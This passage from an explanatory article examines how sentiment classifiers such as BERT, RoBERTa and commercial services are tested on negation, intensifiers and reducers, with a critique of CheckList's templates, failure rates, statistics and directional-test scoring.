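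They tagged the sentences for 18 features, and a sentence could have several tags. The most common were the absence of any sentiment (214), a mixture of praise and criticism (185) and non-standard spelling or hashtags (180). They tagged 97 sentences for negation, 79 for "amplifiers" (their word for intensifiers) and 13 for reducers. Of the 79 intensifiers, 71 were words other than "very", such as "super" and "incredibly". The reducers included "kind of" and "less".

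Two of the datasets, the hotel reviews and the film reviews, had separate labels for strong and ordinary sentiment, so a classifier that ignored an intensifier such as "incredibly" could be marked wrong for answering "positive" instead of "strong positive".

For negation, Barnes and colleagues also compared sentences the classifiers got wrong with sentences they got right. No particular negator stood out as difficult. The average distance between the negator and the sentiment word was similar, at 2.7 words in the errors and 2.5 in the correct answers. Negation of a whole clause, as in "I don't think it is a particularly interesting film", was more common among the errors (8% against 3%) but rare in both groups.

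The large difference was in whether the sentiment word was within the negator's scope. It was outside in 80% of the correctly classified sentences but only 25% of the errors. When it is outside, a classifier can ignore the negator and still answer correctly. Barnes and colleagues took this as a sign that classifiers learn to ignore most negation. Their explanation fits Hossain and colleagues' finding that most negations in SST-2's validation set could be removed without changing the label.

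Barnes and colleagues also used their 836 sentences to compare two versions of BERT, one trained on the 8,544 whole sentences in the treebank's training set and the other on that set's 155,019 labelled phrases. These include short phrases such as "good" and the longer phrases that contain them, such as "not good".

| Sentences | Number tagged | BERT trained on sentences | BERT trained on phrases |
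|---|---|---|---|
| All | 836 | 23.0% | 31.1% |
| Negation | 97 | 23.9% | 38.6% |
| Intensifiers | 79 | 13.9% | 31.9% |
| Reducers | 13 | 7.7% | 23.1% |

Barnes and colleagues concluded that phrase labels mainly help a model combine modifiers with the words they modify. This is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. The figures for reducers amount to an improvement from one correct sentence to three. More seriously, 361 of the 836 sentences came from the treebank itself and were chosen because the sentence-trained BERT, among other models, had got them wrong. As Barnes and colleagues note, that version therefore scores zero on them by construction. The phrase-trained version was not penalized in this way, and the set excluded any film-review sentences that it got wrong but the sentence-trained version got right. On the treebank's ordinary test set, training on phrases improved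 the score only from 53.0% to 55.1%.

### Why a set of errors cannot give an error rate

It is tempting to read the 97 negation sentences as a measure of how badly classifiers handle negation. But the number depends on how many test sentences contained negation to begin with, as well as on how often the classifiers failed on them. In general,

error rate on negation = #(errors that contain negation) / #(all sentences that contain negation)

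A set that contains only errors gives the number of failures on negation but not the total number of sentences with negation, so it can't give a failure rate. The six test sets held about 7,160 sentences between them. If 500 of those contained negation, the 97 errors would mean that all four classifiers failed together on about 19% of them, well above their average. If 1,600 did, the rate would be 6%, and negation would look easier than most other phenomena.

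Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Errudite*, show how looking only at errors can mislead people, using an example from question answering. Several experts believed that a model often failed because it chose a distractor, meaning another name or number of the same kind as the answer. When asked who wrote a piece of music, it might pick the wrong person from the paragraph. Such errors were easy to find, and the 192 of them made up 5.7% of the model's errors. But the model was right on 79% of the questions with a distractor and on 80% of all the questions whose answer was a name, number or similar item, so distractors made almost no difference to its accuracy.

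Wu and colleagues then replaced the wrong answer in each of the 192 paragraphs with a meaningless symbol, and the model switched to the correct answer in 91 cases (48%). So the distractors caused some of the errors, even though they didn't indicate where the model was weak overall. Similarly, a classifier could misread a sentence because of its "not" and still do as well on negated sentences as on others.

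Choosing only sentences that every classifier gets wrong also distorts the set. If BERT mislabeled a sentence because of a negation but the simple word-based model happened to label it correctly, the sentence would be left out. The 97 sentences therefore omit some of BERT's failures on negation, and the set alone doesn't show how many.

The comparison of right and wrong answers is more informative than the count because it includes successes. Suppose that classifiers got 10% of all negated sentences wrong and that Barnes and colleagues' percentages held throughout. Out of 1,000 negated sentences, 100 would be errors, and the negation would bear on the sentiment word in 75 of them. The other 900 would be correct, and the negation would bear on the sentiment word in 180 of them. The error rate would then be 75 / 255, or 29%, where the negation mattered, and 25 / 745, or 3%, where it did not.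 If classifiers got 20% wrong, the two rates would be 48% and 7%. The large gap in both cases supports the view that classifiers were neglecting negation, but the size of the failure depends on the overall error rate on negated sentences, which cannot be calculated from the error set.

The Ohio State team's break rate of 72.6% has a similar limit, since the team chose edits that it expected classifiers to get wrong. The rate describes those 99 pairs and doesn't indicate how often a classifier goes wrong on reviews that people actually write.

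### Natural wording against control

Barnes and colleagues collected sentences exactly as people wrote them, with their hashtags and misspellings, so the sentences can't be criticized as artificial. But they don't come in pairs. If a classifier fails on a tweet that contains a negation, a hashtag and a joke, there is no matching tweet without the negation to show whether the negation caused the error.

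The contest pairs are better for finding the cause of an error. "Made me laugh less than any movie" differs from its original only in the comparison, so a classifier that gives both sentences the same label has missed the comparison. However, some of the English is odd, and the breakers had no way to measure how odd. The labels also rest on the judgement of people who were trying to win. Contrast sets keep most of a real review's wording, and the check on human readers shows that the edited reviews are no harder to understand than the originals. But a review can contain several edits, so contrast sets test whether a classifier can follow a change of opinion and give little evidence of how it handles any one word.

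Templates like CheckList's give tighter control than any of these, at a further cost in natural wording.

To find out how often classifiers fail on "not" in real text, a tester has to draw a random sample of sentences that contain "not", have people label them, and count the classifier's right answers as well as its wrong ones. Editing the "not" out of each sentence would then show how many of the errors the word had caused.

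## The CheckList negation tests of 2020

The tester chooses the pattern for sentences made from a template, so there is little doubt about which feature each one contains. Ribeiro and colleagues built CheckList, a method inspired by software engineering, around such sentences. It needs only a classifier's outputs, so the team could run the same sentences on services sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon and on two research models.

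### The grid and the three kinds of test

A CheckList tester starts with a grid. Each row is a capability, meaning a skill that a language task may require, and each column is a type of test. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten starting capabilities, including vocabulary, negation, typing errors, names, fairness towards social groups and the order of events. For each cell, the tester considers how to test that capability with that type of test. A cell can hold several tests or none.

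A minimum functionality test is a set of short sentences with known labels, much like the small checks that programmers write for a single function. "The food is not poor" comes from one of these. The classifier fails a sentence if it gives a label that the tester does not accept, and the score is the failure rate:

failure rate = #(cases where the model breaks the expectation) / #(cases)

An invariance test changes a detail that should not affect the prediction, such as the city named in a tweet about an airline. In the sentiment tests, a model failed a case if its predicted label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1.

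A directional test changes the input in a way that should move the output in one direction, or at least not in the other. Ribeiro and colleagues added phrases like "You are lame." to the end of tweets and counted a failure when the sentiment score rose by more than 0.1. CheckList also uses this type of test for intensifiers and reducers.

Invariance and directional tests compare a model's answers with each other, so the tweets need no labels. But a classifier that gives the same output for every text would pass all of these tests.

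The published grid for Google's service lists vocabulary failure rates of 15.0% for minimum functionality, 16.2% for invariance and 34.6% for directional tests. For negation, it lists only a minimum functionality rate, 76.4%, and marks the other two cells as not applicable. The paper therefore tests negation with labelled sentences and does not report how each model classified the same sentences without the negator.

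### Filling a template

The 76.4% comes from the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." The words in braces are slots, and each slot has a list of words that can fill it. A short version, using entries that Ribeiro and colleagues give as examples, has these lists:

- NEGATION: didn't, can't say I
- POS_VERB: love, like
- THING: food, flight, service

The program makes every possible combination, so the number of sentences is the product of the lengths of the lists:

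2 × 2 × 3 = 12

Six of the twelve sentences begin with "I didn't", such as "I didn't love the food." The other six begin with "I can't say I", such as "I can't say I like the service." The expected label for all twelve is "negative". A third negator would add six more sentences, and lists of 10, 20 and 30 words would produce 6,000 sentences.

A service fails the case whether it labels "I didn't love the food" neutral or positive. Neutral is a much smaller mistake, and some readers might not call it a mistake, but the failure rate alone doesn't distinguish the two.

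Testers tend to run out of words for the slots, so CheckList includes a masked language model, which is trained to predict hidden words in a sentence. For English, it uses RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with a similar design and more training. Given "I really {mask} the flight.", RoBERTa suggests words such as "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". The tester then sorts the suggestions into positive, negative and neutral lists and can reuse them in other templates.

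The suggested words need sorting because the model offers words that fit the sentence, whatever their sentiment. In *CheckList*, the page that accompanies the software, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) ask for replacements for "good" in "This is a good movie." and get "great", "horror", "bad", "terrible" and "cult". A tester who used all five as positive words would count some of a classifier's correct answers as failures.

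The software can also edit existing text by inserting a negation, turning "John is a man" into "John is not a man". This makes a minimal pair automatically but does not label the new sentence. When Khurana and colleagues adapted CheckList's tests to film reviews, they added negations to real sentences this way and found that whether the label flipped depended on where the negation went. They left those results out of their conclusions. They also left out their template sentences with negated negative words, because such sentences can be neutral and their classifier had only two labels.

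### The four negation tests

Ribeiro and colleagues ran the sentiment tests in November 2019 and got similar results when they retested the commercial services in April 2020. The two research models were BERT and RoBERTa, both fine-tuned on SST-2. The paper's main table lists four negation tests, with failure rates in per cent.

| Example | Accepted labels | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
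|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The food is not poor. | positive, neutral | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| This aircraft is not private. | neutral | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't. | positive, neutral | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great. | negative | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

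Every failure rate is a multiple of 0.2%, which is consistent with 500 sentences per test, and the released test file is named "tests_n500". If so, RoBERTa failed 13 of the "not poor" sentences and Google's service failed 271.

The test accepts both "positive" and "neutral" for "not poor", which agrees with how people rate phrases like "not bad" but makes the test lenient. A classifier choosing among the three labels at random would fail only a third of the sentences, so Google's service did worse than chance on one of the simplest negations in English.

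A classifier that ignored every negator but was otherwise perfect would fail all the sentences like "not poor", "but it wasn't" and "given it's a Tuesday", and none of those like "not private". One that always answered "negative" would fail every sentence in the first three rows and pass every one in the last. The commercial services performed much like the negator-ignoring classifier on "but it wasn't" and "given it's a Tuesday", failing between 90.4% and 100% of the sentences. They did not on "not poor", where Microsoft's service answered acceptably more than 80% of the time. The services probably often accounted for a negator close to the sentiment word, but almost never for one that came after it or a clause earlier.

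The Tuesday sentences put neutral words between the negator and "great", which may explain why some of the models failed. The table has no row for the same sentences without the insertion, such as "I wouldn't say that this pilot was great", so it can't confirm this. There is reason to doubt that explanation for Google's service, because it also failed 76.4% of the short sentences from the template above, where the negator comes directly before the verb.

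The "not private" sentences can help detect a classifier that treats "not" as a mildly negative word. Such a classifier would label them negative, when the correct label is neutral. The failure rates of about 40% for Microsoft and Google and 74.2% for Amazon are consistent with that shortcut, but the table does not show which wrong labels the classifiers gave, and some may have been "positive".

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote tests for many capabilities and printed a subset with high failure rates, so the table's four rows do not measure the models' average performance on negation. They are good evidence that particular models failed on particular constructions in 2019. The two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, were trained on the same film reviews, yet BERT failed 84.8% of the "but it wasn't" sentences and RoBERTa failed 7.2%, so the training labels alone can't account for BERT's failures.

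### High accuracy on the negated sentences of SST-2

Ribeiro and colleagues also measured accuracy on the SST-2 validation sentences that contain some form of negation, which they reported as 18% of the set. BERT labelled 91.5% of these sentences correctly and RoBERTa 93.9%, compared with 92.7% and 94.8% on the whole validation set.

By this count, about 157 of the 872 sentences contain a negation. BERT got about 13 of those wrong, and about 51 of the other 715, so its error rate was 8.5% with negation and 7.1% without. RoBERTa's error rates, calculated the same way, were 6.1% and 4.9%. These differences are too small to make a developer suspect a problem with negation.

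The Learning Interpretability Tool is a program that lets people inspect a model's answers. In its tutorial *Exploring a Sentiment Classifier*, a search of the development set finds 67 items containing "not", and a BERT classifier gets 91% of them right.

Part of the explanation is that a classifier can often ignore the negation in a review and still get the label right, as Hossain and colleagues found. They also tested a RoBERTa classifier, whose F1 score was 0.94 on sentences with no negation, 0.95 where the negation made no difference to the label, and 0.86 where it did. The drop is therefore confined to sentences where the negation matters, and a score over all the sentences hides much of it.

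This can't be the whole explanation, because BERT must have handled most of the negations that did matter. Hossain and colleagues found that separate words such as "not" and "never" decided the label in 42.3% of cases, against 23% for prefixes and endings such as "un-". If the 42.3% rate holds for the 157 sentences, negation decides the label in about 66 of them. A classifier that ignored negators would get all 66 wrong, so its accuracy on the 157 could be no higher than 58%. BERT made only 13 errors. Even if all 13 were among the 66, it would still have got 53 of them right, or 80%.

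BERT handled most of the negations in film reviews but misclassified most sentences of two kinds that Ribeiro and colleagues wrote. These results are compatible because SST-2 sentences come from the reviews, where constructions like "I thought it would be awful, but it wasn't" are probably uncommon. If five of the 872 sentences had that form, misclassifying all five would lower BERT's accuracy by 0.6 points.

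The change of subject from film reviews, which the models were trained on, to flights in the CheckList sentences does not seem to explain BERT's failures on negation. In the paper's vocabulary test, which used short sentences with a plain sentiment word, such as "That cabin crew is extraordinary.", BERT failed 0.0% of cases and RoBERTa 0.2%. The models could classify the sentiment words, so BERT's failures came from something in how the negated sentences combined them.

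Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the original dataset can be misleading, which is reasonable for BERT on the "but it wasn't" sentences. But BERT's 84.8% failure rate on those sentences, like the Ohio State team's break rate, doesn't measure how often it goes wrong on real reviews. RoBERTa's test results conflict less with its accuracy, since it failed only 2.6% of the "not poor" sentences and 7.2% of the "but it wasn't" ones.

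### The missing neutral label

BERT and RoBERTa had their highest failure rates, 98.4% and 95.4%, on the "not private" sentences. These rates don't by themselves show that the models misunderstand negation, because both models also failed most of the suite's neutral sentences without negation, such as "The company is Australian." BERT failed 94.6% of those and RoBERTa 81.8%.

The cause lies in the training data. SST-2 has no neutral label, so an answer from either model counted as neutral only if the probability of "positive" fell in the middle third. In terms of the two raw scores, this happens only when

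|score(positive) − score(negative)| < ln 2 ≈ 0.69

In the Hugging Face course example, the two scores were 3.17 apart. Training on two labels rewards a network for separating the scores on every training sentence, so a neutral statement about an aircraft will get close scores only by chance. BERT's scores were close on about one plain neutral sentence in twenty.

The convention affects the other rows too. BERT passes a "not poor" sentence if it gives "positive" a probability of at least one third, which is easier than reaching the usual cut-off of one half. It passes a Tuesday sentence only if that probability is below one third, which is harder than staying below one half. Some of the 74.0% that it fails may therefore be sentences that BERT would label negative in ordinary use. The published rates don't show how many.

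### Why negation needs an affirmative partner

The plain neutral sentences are a rough control for the "not private" sentences. The table below compares the two failure rates, in per cent. The last two columns compare the rates for a pair of tests that CheckList files under a different capability, because they are about who holds an opinion. Their sentences have the form "Do I think the pilot was fantastic?" followed by either "Yes." or "No."

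| Model | Plain neutral | Negated neutral | Question, "Yes." | Question, "No." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0 | 40.4 | 9.0 | 96.8 |
| Google | 7.6 | 39.6 | 57.6 | 90.8 |
| Amazon | 4.8 | 74.2 | 20.8 | 81.6 |
| BERT | 94.6 | 98.4 | 3.6 | 55.4 |
| RoBERTa | 81.8 | 95.4 | 3.0 | 54.8 |

If the neutral sentences had come in pairs that differed only by "not", adding the word could have turned at most 5.4% of BERT's answers from right to wrong, because BERT classified only 5.4% of the plain sentences correctly. It must have done so for at least 3.8%, because BERT's failure rate rose from 94.6% to 98.4%. The corresponding range for Amazon's service is 69.4% to 74.2%. Both models failed most of the negated sentences, but on this assumption "not" caused most of Amazon's failures and very few of BERT's.

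The ranges are only approximate because they assume that the plain and negated sentences are paired. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote them as separate tests, and the adjectives may differ. Even so, the ranges show that the 98.4% is not evidence about how BERT handles negation. In 2021, Ribeiro and colleagues published a shorter version of the paper, and its table keeps the other three negation tests but omits this one.

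A failure rate can also miss a real effect. For example, one hypothetical two-label classifier might give "This aircraft is private" a 0.90 probability of being positive and "This aircraft is not private" 0.88, while another gives them 0.90 and 0.05. Both classifiers fail both sentences because none of these outputs is near 0.5. But "not" barely affects the first classifier and strongly affects the second, which evidently treats it as a negative word. This difference is visible only when the outputs for the two sentences are compared.

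The "Yes" and "No" tests come closest to minimal pairs, since the final word is the only planned difference. BERT's failure rate rises from 3.6% to 55.4%, so here its trouble does come from the negative answer. (The paper prints "neg" as the expected label for a question ending "exceptional? Yes." This must be a misprint, because BERT and RoBERTa could hardly have passed about 97% of the test if the suite had used that label.)

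The 55.4% failure rate may come from the classifier treating "No." as a negative word. If about half of the questions contained a positive word and half a negative one, such a classifier would get "fantastic? No." right and "bad? No." wrong, and fail about 50% of the test. BERT and RoBERTa are both near that figure. This is a guess, because the published rate doesn't separate the two kinds of question, but a tester with the released predictions could check it in a few minutes.

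The nearest control for the "not poor" sentences is the test of plain sentences with a sentiment word. The failure rates on that test were 4.0% for Microsoft, 15.0% for Google, 2.8% for Amazon, 0.0% for BERT and 0.2% for RoBERTa. These are all well below the rates on "not poor", so negation is a plausible cause of the failures in each case. The control is imperfect because the plain test also contains positive words, and a classifier could be weaker on "poor" and "lousy" than on "extraordinary".

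A tester using the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." would need almost no extra work to pair each negated sentence with its un-negated version. Leaving out the negator gives six sentences, such as "I love the food.", which serve as partners for all twelve negated ones. The tester can then compare the classifier's outputs within each pair and report pair accuracy or direction rate as well as the failure rate.

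### Why 500 sentences are not 500 trials

BERT's failure rate on "not poor" was 13.2% across 500 sentences. If those sentences were independent trials, the 95% margin of error would be about 3 points either way. But the sentences in a template test share most of their words, and a classifier that gets one wrong is likely to get its near copies wrong too, so the true margin is probably wider.

Suppose a classifier understands "didn't" but ignores "can't say I". It fails six of the sentences in the twelve-sentence example, or 50%. If the tester extends the list of things from three to 100, it fails 200 of 400 sentences. The rate is still 50%, but the margin of error from the usual formula falls from about 28 points to about 5. The tester has learned nothing more about negation, because the test still contains only two negators, one of which the classifier understands.

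The failure rate also depends on which words the tester put in the lists. If the tester adds "don't" and the classifier handles it correctly, the rate falls from 50% to 33%, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applies clustered standard errors, a standard statistical method for grouped observations, to tests of language models. Its example of a group is several questions about the same passage of text. Each question counts as a full observation if the scores within a group are unrelated, but counts for less as they become more correlated, until a group with perfectly correlated scores counts as a single observation.

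*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a formula for the same idea from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (n − 1)

Here n is the average group size and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would carry the same information. The correlation for CheckList's sentences is unknown, so the 0.2 below is invented.

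| Test | Items per template | Design effect | Equivalent independent items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 sentences from 1 template | 500 | 100.8 | about 5 |
| 500 sentences from 50 templates | 10 | 2.8 | about 179 |

Writing more templates therefore improves a test much more than lengthening the word lists. A tester with only one template also can't estimate ρ from the results, because there is no second group to compare. Even a handful of templates is too few for the usual correction. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum and notes that the corrected standard errors are too small when there are few groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns of the same kind of failure, based on simulations of grouped questions.

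The formula simplifies by treating each template as one group. In practice the groups overlap, because sentences from different templates may share a negator, and sentences from one template may share an adjective or a noun. It helps to report the failure rate separately for each negator and each sentence pattern. In the invented example, that would give 0% for "didn't" and 100% for "can't say I", which describes the classifier far better than the combined rate of 50%.

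The published rates are exact for the sentences in the suite, because a classifier normally gives the same answer to the same sentence every time. For the same reason, a gap between models on those sentences, such as 84.8% against 7.2%, is not a sampling accident. But "BERT fails 84.8% of the time when the negation comes at the end" is uncertain as a statement about English in general. The test's two printed examples are "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" and "I thought I would dislike that plane, but I didn't", and a writer can put a negation at the end of a sentence in many other ways.

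### What happened when other people used it

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to know whether CheckList would help people who already tested their models carefully, so they approached the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service. Ribeiro worked at Microsoft Research, so this was not an outside audit. The sentiment team had its own benchmarks, including one for negation, and added new examples after customers reported bugs.

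In a session of about five hours, the team thought of roughly 30 tests without having seen the researchers' own, and had time to implement about 20. Some covered forms of negation that the published templates don't contain. "I wish it was good" has no negator but implies that the thing is not good. "There was no {AC}" is a complaint only if the customer expected air conditioning. The team reported finding many bugs it had not known about and said that CheckList tested negation much more thoroughly than the team's own benchmark had. The paper doesn't give the number of bugs or compare the results with what five hours of ordinary testing would have found.

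The other study had a comparison group, though the task was different. Eighteen people with experience in language processing, eight from industry and ten from universities, had two hours to test a BERT model that decides whether two questions on the website Quora mean the same thing. The researchers split them into three equal groups. One got no guidance, one got a list of capabilities, and one got the list plus templates and word suggestions. Participants wrote only minimum functionality tests and rated each bug's severity from 1 to 5. The table gives averages per person, and its last row counts bugs with a severity of 3 or more.

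| | No guidance | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Sentences or pairs per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Ribeiro and colleagues stress that people with CheckList found almost three times as many bugs. Most of that gain came with the list of capabilities, which took the average from 2.2 bugs to 5.5. People without the list wrote tests on typing errors, vocabulary and synonyms, plus a few on who did what to whom, and didn't cover negation. Templates then made each test about 40 times as large but raised the average only to 6.2 bugs, a small difference for groups of six people whose results varied a good deal. A small gain is roughly what one would expect if the extra sentences were mostly near copies of each other.

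## CheckList tests for intensifiers and reducers

CheckList tests intensifiers and reducers with directional tests, which compare the classifier's probabilities for a sentence with and without the degree word. Its negation tests instead give each sentence a correct label, which doesn't work for degree words because "good" and "very good" are usually both positive.

### Scoring a directional test

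A directional test needs an expected direction and a tolerance. In the CheckList software, Ribeiro and colleagues write the two together in one line:

`Expect.monotonic(label=1, increasing=False, tolerance=0.1)`

This line belongs to a test that adds an unfavourable remark, such as "Anyway, I thought it was bad.", to the end of a short review. The setting `label=1` selects the positive label, and `increasing=False` means that its probability should not rise. The tolerance forgives a rise of up to 0.1. If p(a) is the probability of "positive" for the original text and p(b) for the changed one, a comparison fails only when

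p(b) − p(a) > 0.1

For a favourable remark, a classifier fails the test if its probability drops by more than 0.1. After an insult, a classifier passes if its probability rises from 0.60 to 0.68 but fails if it rises to 0.75.

Label 1 means "positive" in the line above but "neutral" in the prediction files for the released sentiment suite, where 0 is negative and 2 is positive. AllenNLP, a software library for language research, has its own version of the suite, in which label 1 means "negative" by default, according to AllenNLP's *sentiment_analysis_suite*. A tester who used the line with AllenNLP's numbering would wrongly fail classifiers that become more negative after an insult.

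One original text can have several changed versions. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, count a test case as passed only if every version passes. The software's example adds three different remarks to each of seven reviews, which makes 21 comparisons but seven cases. A classifier that mishandled one of the three remarks in every review would fail a third of the comparisons and all seven cases.

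### The tests that add "very" or "somewhat"

The released suite has tests that add an intensifier, such as "really" or "very", or a reducer, such as "a little" or "somewhat". Luz de Araujo and Roth explain that both tests track the label that the classifier gave to the original sentence, whether that label was positive or negative. If q is the probability of that label and t is the tolerance, the failures are:

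intensifier added: q(a) − q(b) > t

reducer added: q(b) − q(a) > t

An intensifier should not lower the probability that the classifier gives its original label, and a reducer should not raise it. Luz de Araujo and Roth's formulas allow no tolerance (t = 0), while CheckList usually allows 0.1. Suppose a classifier labels "The room is dirty" negative with a probability of 0.94. With a tolerance of 0.1, it fails the intensifier test if "very dirty" takes that probability below 0.84. It cannot fail the reducer test, because "somewhat dirty" would have to take the probability above 1.04.

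The results table in the CheckList paper omits both tests. It favours tests with high failure rates, so the omission suggests that the five models rarely failed these two. A tester can compute the exact rates from the released predictions. AllenNLP's documentation says that its suite was built with CheckList's word suggestions. It encourages users to add and modify tests but gives no failure rates.

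### Three classifiers that pass both tests

The three classifiers below are invented. The numbers are the probability of "positive" for a sentence about hotel staff.

| Classifier | "helpful" | "very helpful" | "somewhat helpful" | Intensifier test | Reducer test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.62 | pass | pass |
| Ignores degree words | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | pass | pass |
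| Near the ceiling | 0.990 | 0.950 | 0.997 | pass | pass |

The responsive classifier's prediction moves in the right direction both times. The classifier that ignores degree words doesn't change its prediction either time, and it passes because the test only penalises movement in the wrong direction. A program that deleted every "very" and "somewhat" before classifying the text would score 100% on both tests. The prediction from the classifier near the ceiling moves in the wrong direction both times, but by less than 0.1.

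A perfect score therefore doesn't show that a classifier reacts to degree words at all. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly warn that passing their fairness tests shows only that a model is not unfair enough to fail those simple checks.

Luz de Araujo and Roth trained a BERT classifier further on only the suite's directional and invariance tests, not its labelled sentences. The model exploited this leniency by giving nearly every text from the same source the same label. It labelled 95.18% of the SST-2 test sentences negative, although only 47.25% were. On the suite's labelled sentences, it labelled 0.29% negative, although 43.42% were.

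Another test in the suite puts "I used to think" in front of a statement, as in "I used to think this is an incredible food", and the classifier passes if it does not become more confident. A classifier that gave both versions a 0.97 probability of being positive would pass, even though the longer sentence implies that the speaker has changed their mind.

### How often a reducer test can fail

A two-label classifier gives its chosen label a probability of at least 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.1, it can fail a reducer case only if that probability starts between 0.5 and 0.9.

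Few predictions fall in that range. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that a BERT classifier trained on SST-2 had an average confidence of 0.97 on the suite, and they concluded that some of the directional tests were impossible to fail. With that average, at most 30% of predictions (0.03/0.1) can have a confidence below 0.9. If the original sentences in the reducer test have the same average confidence as the whole suite, at least 70% of the reducer cases are impossible to fail. The average is probably higher for short sentences with a plain sentiment word.

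The intensifier test doesn't have this problem, because a probability of 0.97 can fall a long way. It can still fail a classifier that responds correctly, since the rule uses the classifier's original label, not the correct one. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels "The room is dirty" positive with a probability of 0.55, and "very dirty" lowers this to 0.30. The new label, negative, is correct, but the test records a failure because the probability of the original label fell by 0.25.

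Applying the same rule to three labels causes a similar error. If a classifier calls "The hotel is quiet" neutral and "The hotel is very quiet" positive, the case fails because the probability of "neutral" has fallen. A tester can avoid both errors by setting the expected direction from the sentiment word, as direction rate does, and checking the label of the plain sentence first.

It also helps to report the number of cases that could have failed. "No failures in 500 cases" means much less if only 40 of them started below 0.9. A suite's mean pass rate can hide this, because tests that are nearly impossible to fail raise it.

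### What the published directional tests found

The paper reports failure rates, given here in per cent, for the two tests that add a positive or a negative phrase to tweets about airlines.

| Added phrase | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, such as "You are extraordinary." | 12.6 | 12.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 10.2 |
| Unfavourable, such as "You are lame." | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

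The high rates are the informative ones, because a classifier that ignored the insult would not produce them. In about a third of cases, adding an insult made the score from Google's service clearly more positive. One possible cause is that the service scores each sentence and takes the mean, so that adding a mild insult to a furious tweet makes the overall score less negative. The failure would then come from how the service combines sentences, not from misunderstanding "lame".

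BERT's failure rates of 0.2 and 0.0 on the directional tests are harder to interpret, because a classifier that did not respond to sentiment words would also pass. BERT probably does respond to words like "lame", since it made no errors on the suite's labelled sentences with plain sentiment words.

Low failure rates also make it hard to compare models. *ER-Test* (2022) examines ways of training language models to rely on the words that people consider important. In one of its comparisons, six training set-ups had failure rates from 1.07% to 2.84% on a test that adds sentiment words to texts about flights. The reported spread for each rate was at least half the rate, so the test barely distinguished the set-ups.

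### A question that depends on the degree word

CheckList also has a test in which ignoring the intensifier should produce wrong answers. It is in the reading comprehension suite, where a model answers questions about a short passage. In one example, the passage is "Anna is worried about the project. Matthew is extremely worried about the project." and the question is who is least worried. BERT answered "Matthew" instead of "Anna", and it failed 91.3% of the cases in this test.

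Without "extremely", the passage would give no reason to prefer either name. A model that ignored the word and picked a name at random would fail about half the time, whereas BERT failed 91.3% of the time. If the test had equal numbers of "most" and "least" questions, always choosing the person described as "extremely" worried would not explain this result either, because that strategy would get every "most" question right. With that split, BERT would have failed at least 82.6% of each kind.

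The question, rather than the degree word, could still be causing the failures. The same model failed 20.0% of a simpler test that used comparisons such as "Victoria is younger than Dylan" and asked who was less young, so it could answer many questions containing "less". This is a weak control, though, because the wording of the passages differs too. The model was also a larger BERT trained to answer questions, so its 91.3% failure rate is little evidence of how a sentiment classifier treats "extremely". The test's design is still useful because it makes the correct answer depend on the degree word.

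### Whether "very good" should raise the probability

Mohammad describes intensifiers as words that add emotion to a statement without changing whether it is true. But a two-label classifier's probability mainly reflects its confidence in the label. Luz de Araujo and Roth object that the suite's tests "confuse prediction confidence with sentiment intensity", since a low probability can also mean that a sentence is difficult or ambiguous.

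The training labels support their objection. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank grades phrases from 0 (very negative) to 4 (very positive). AllenNLP's *stanford sentiment tree bank* explains that the two-label version merges grades 3 and 4 into "positive" and grades 0 and 1 into "negative". "Good" and "very good" then have the same label, and the training penalty for each is −ln p(positive). This penalty pushes both probabilities towards 1 and does not favour a higher probability for "very good" than for "good".

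A reducer can make a label more certain. "The room was warm" could be praise, a complaint or a plain description, but "The room was a little warm" is almost certainly a complaint. If a classifier's probability for "negative" rose from 0.55 to 0.85, the change would be reasonable, but the classifier would fail the reducer test.

Classifiers may be justified in being somewhat more confident, on average, when a sentence contains an intensifier. Intensifiers usually signal that the writer has an opinion, which should make the label easier to predict. *Linguistically Regularized LSTM for Sentiment Classification* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2016) offers some support. Its baseline, a network that processes a sentence word by word in both directions, correctly labelled 79.3% of film-review sentences as positive or negative, and 83.2% of those with words such as "very", "absolutely" or "too". With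 the treebank's five grades, the figures were 46.5% and 48.8%. But these were different sentences and not minimal pairs, so the intensifiers may not have caused the difference.

So "very good" should tend to raise the probability, but a fall in a single pair isn't clearly an error, because confidence is related to strength of sentiment but isn't the same thing. In *Using LLMs to Establish Implicit User Sentiment of Software Desirability* (2024), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 scored the sentiment of words people had chosen to describe software and separately stated their confidence. Both were highly confident about a clearly positive set of words, which they scored 0.82 and 0.90, and about a clearly negative one, which they scored 0.09 and 0.20. They consistently reported medium confidence for a set in the middle of the scale, so high confidence indicated that a set was near one end but not which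 end.

### Comparing log-odds

One reply to the ceiling problem is to compare log-odds instead of probabilities:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

For a two-label classifier that uses softmax, this equals the difference between the two raw scores and has no upper limit. The table gives the converted probabilities for the three invented classifiers.

| Classifier | Log-odds for "helpful" | Change with "very" | Change with "somewhat" |
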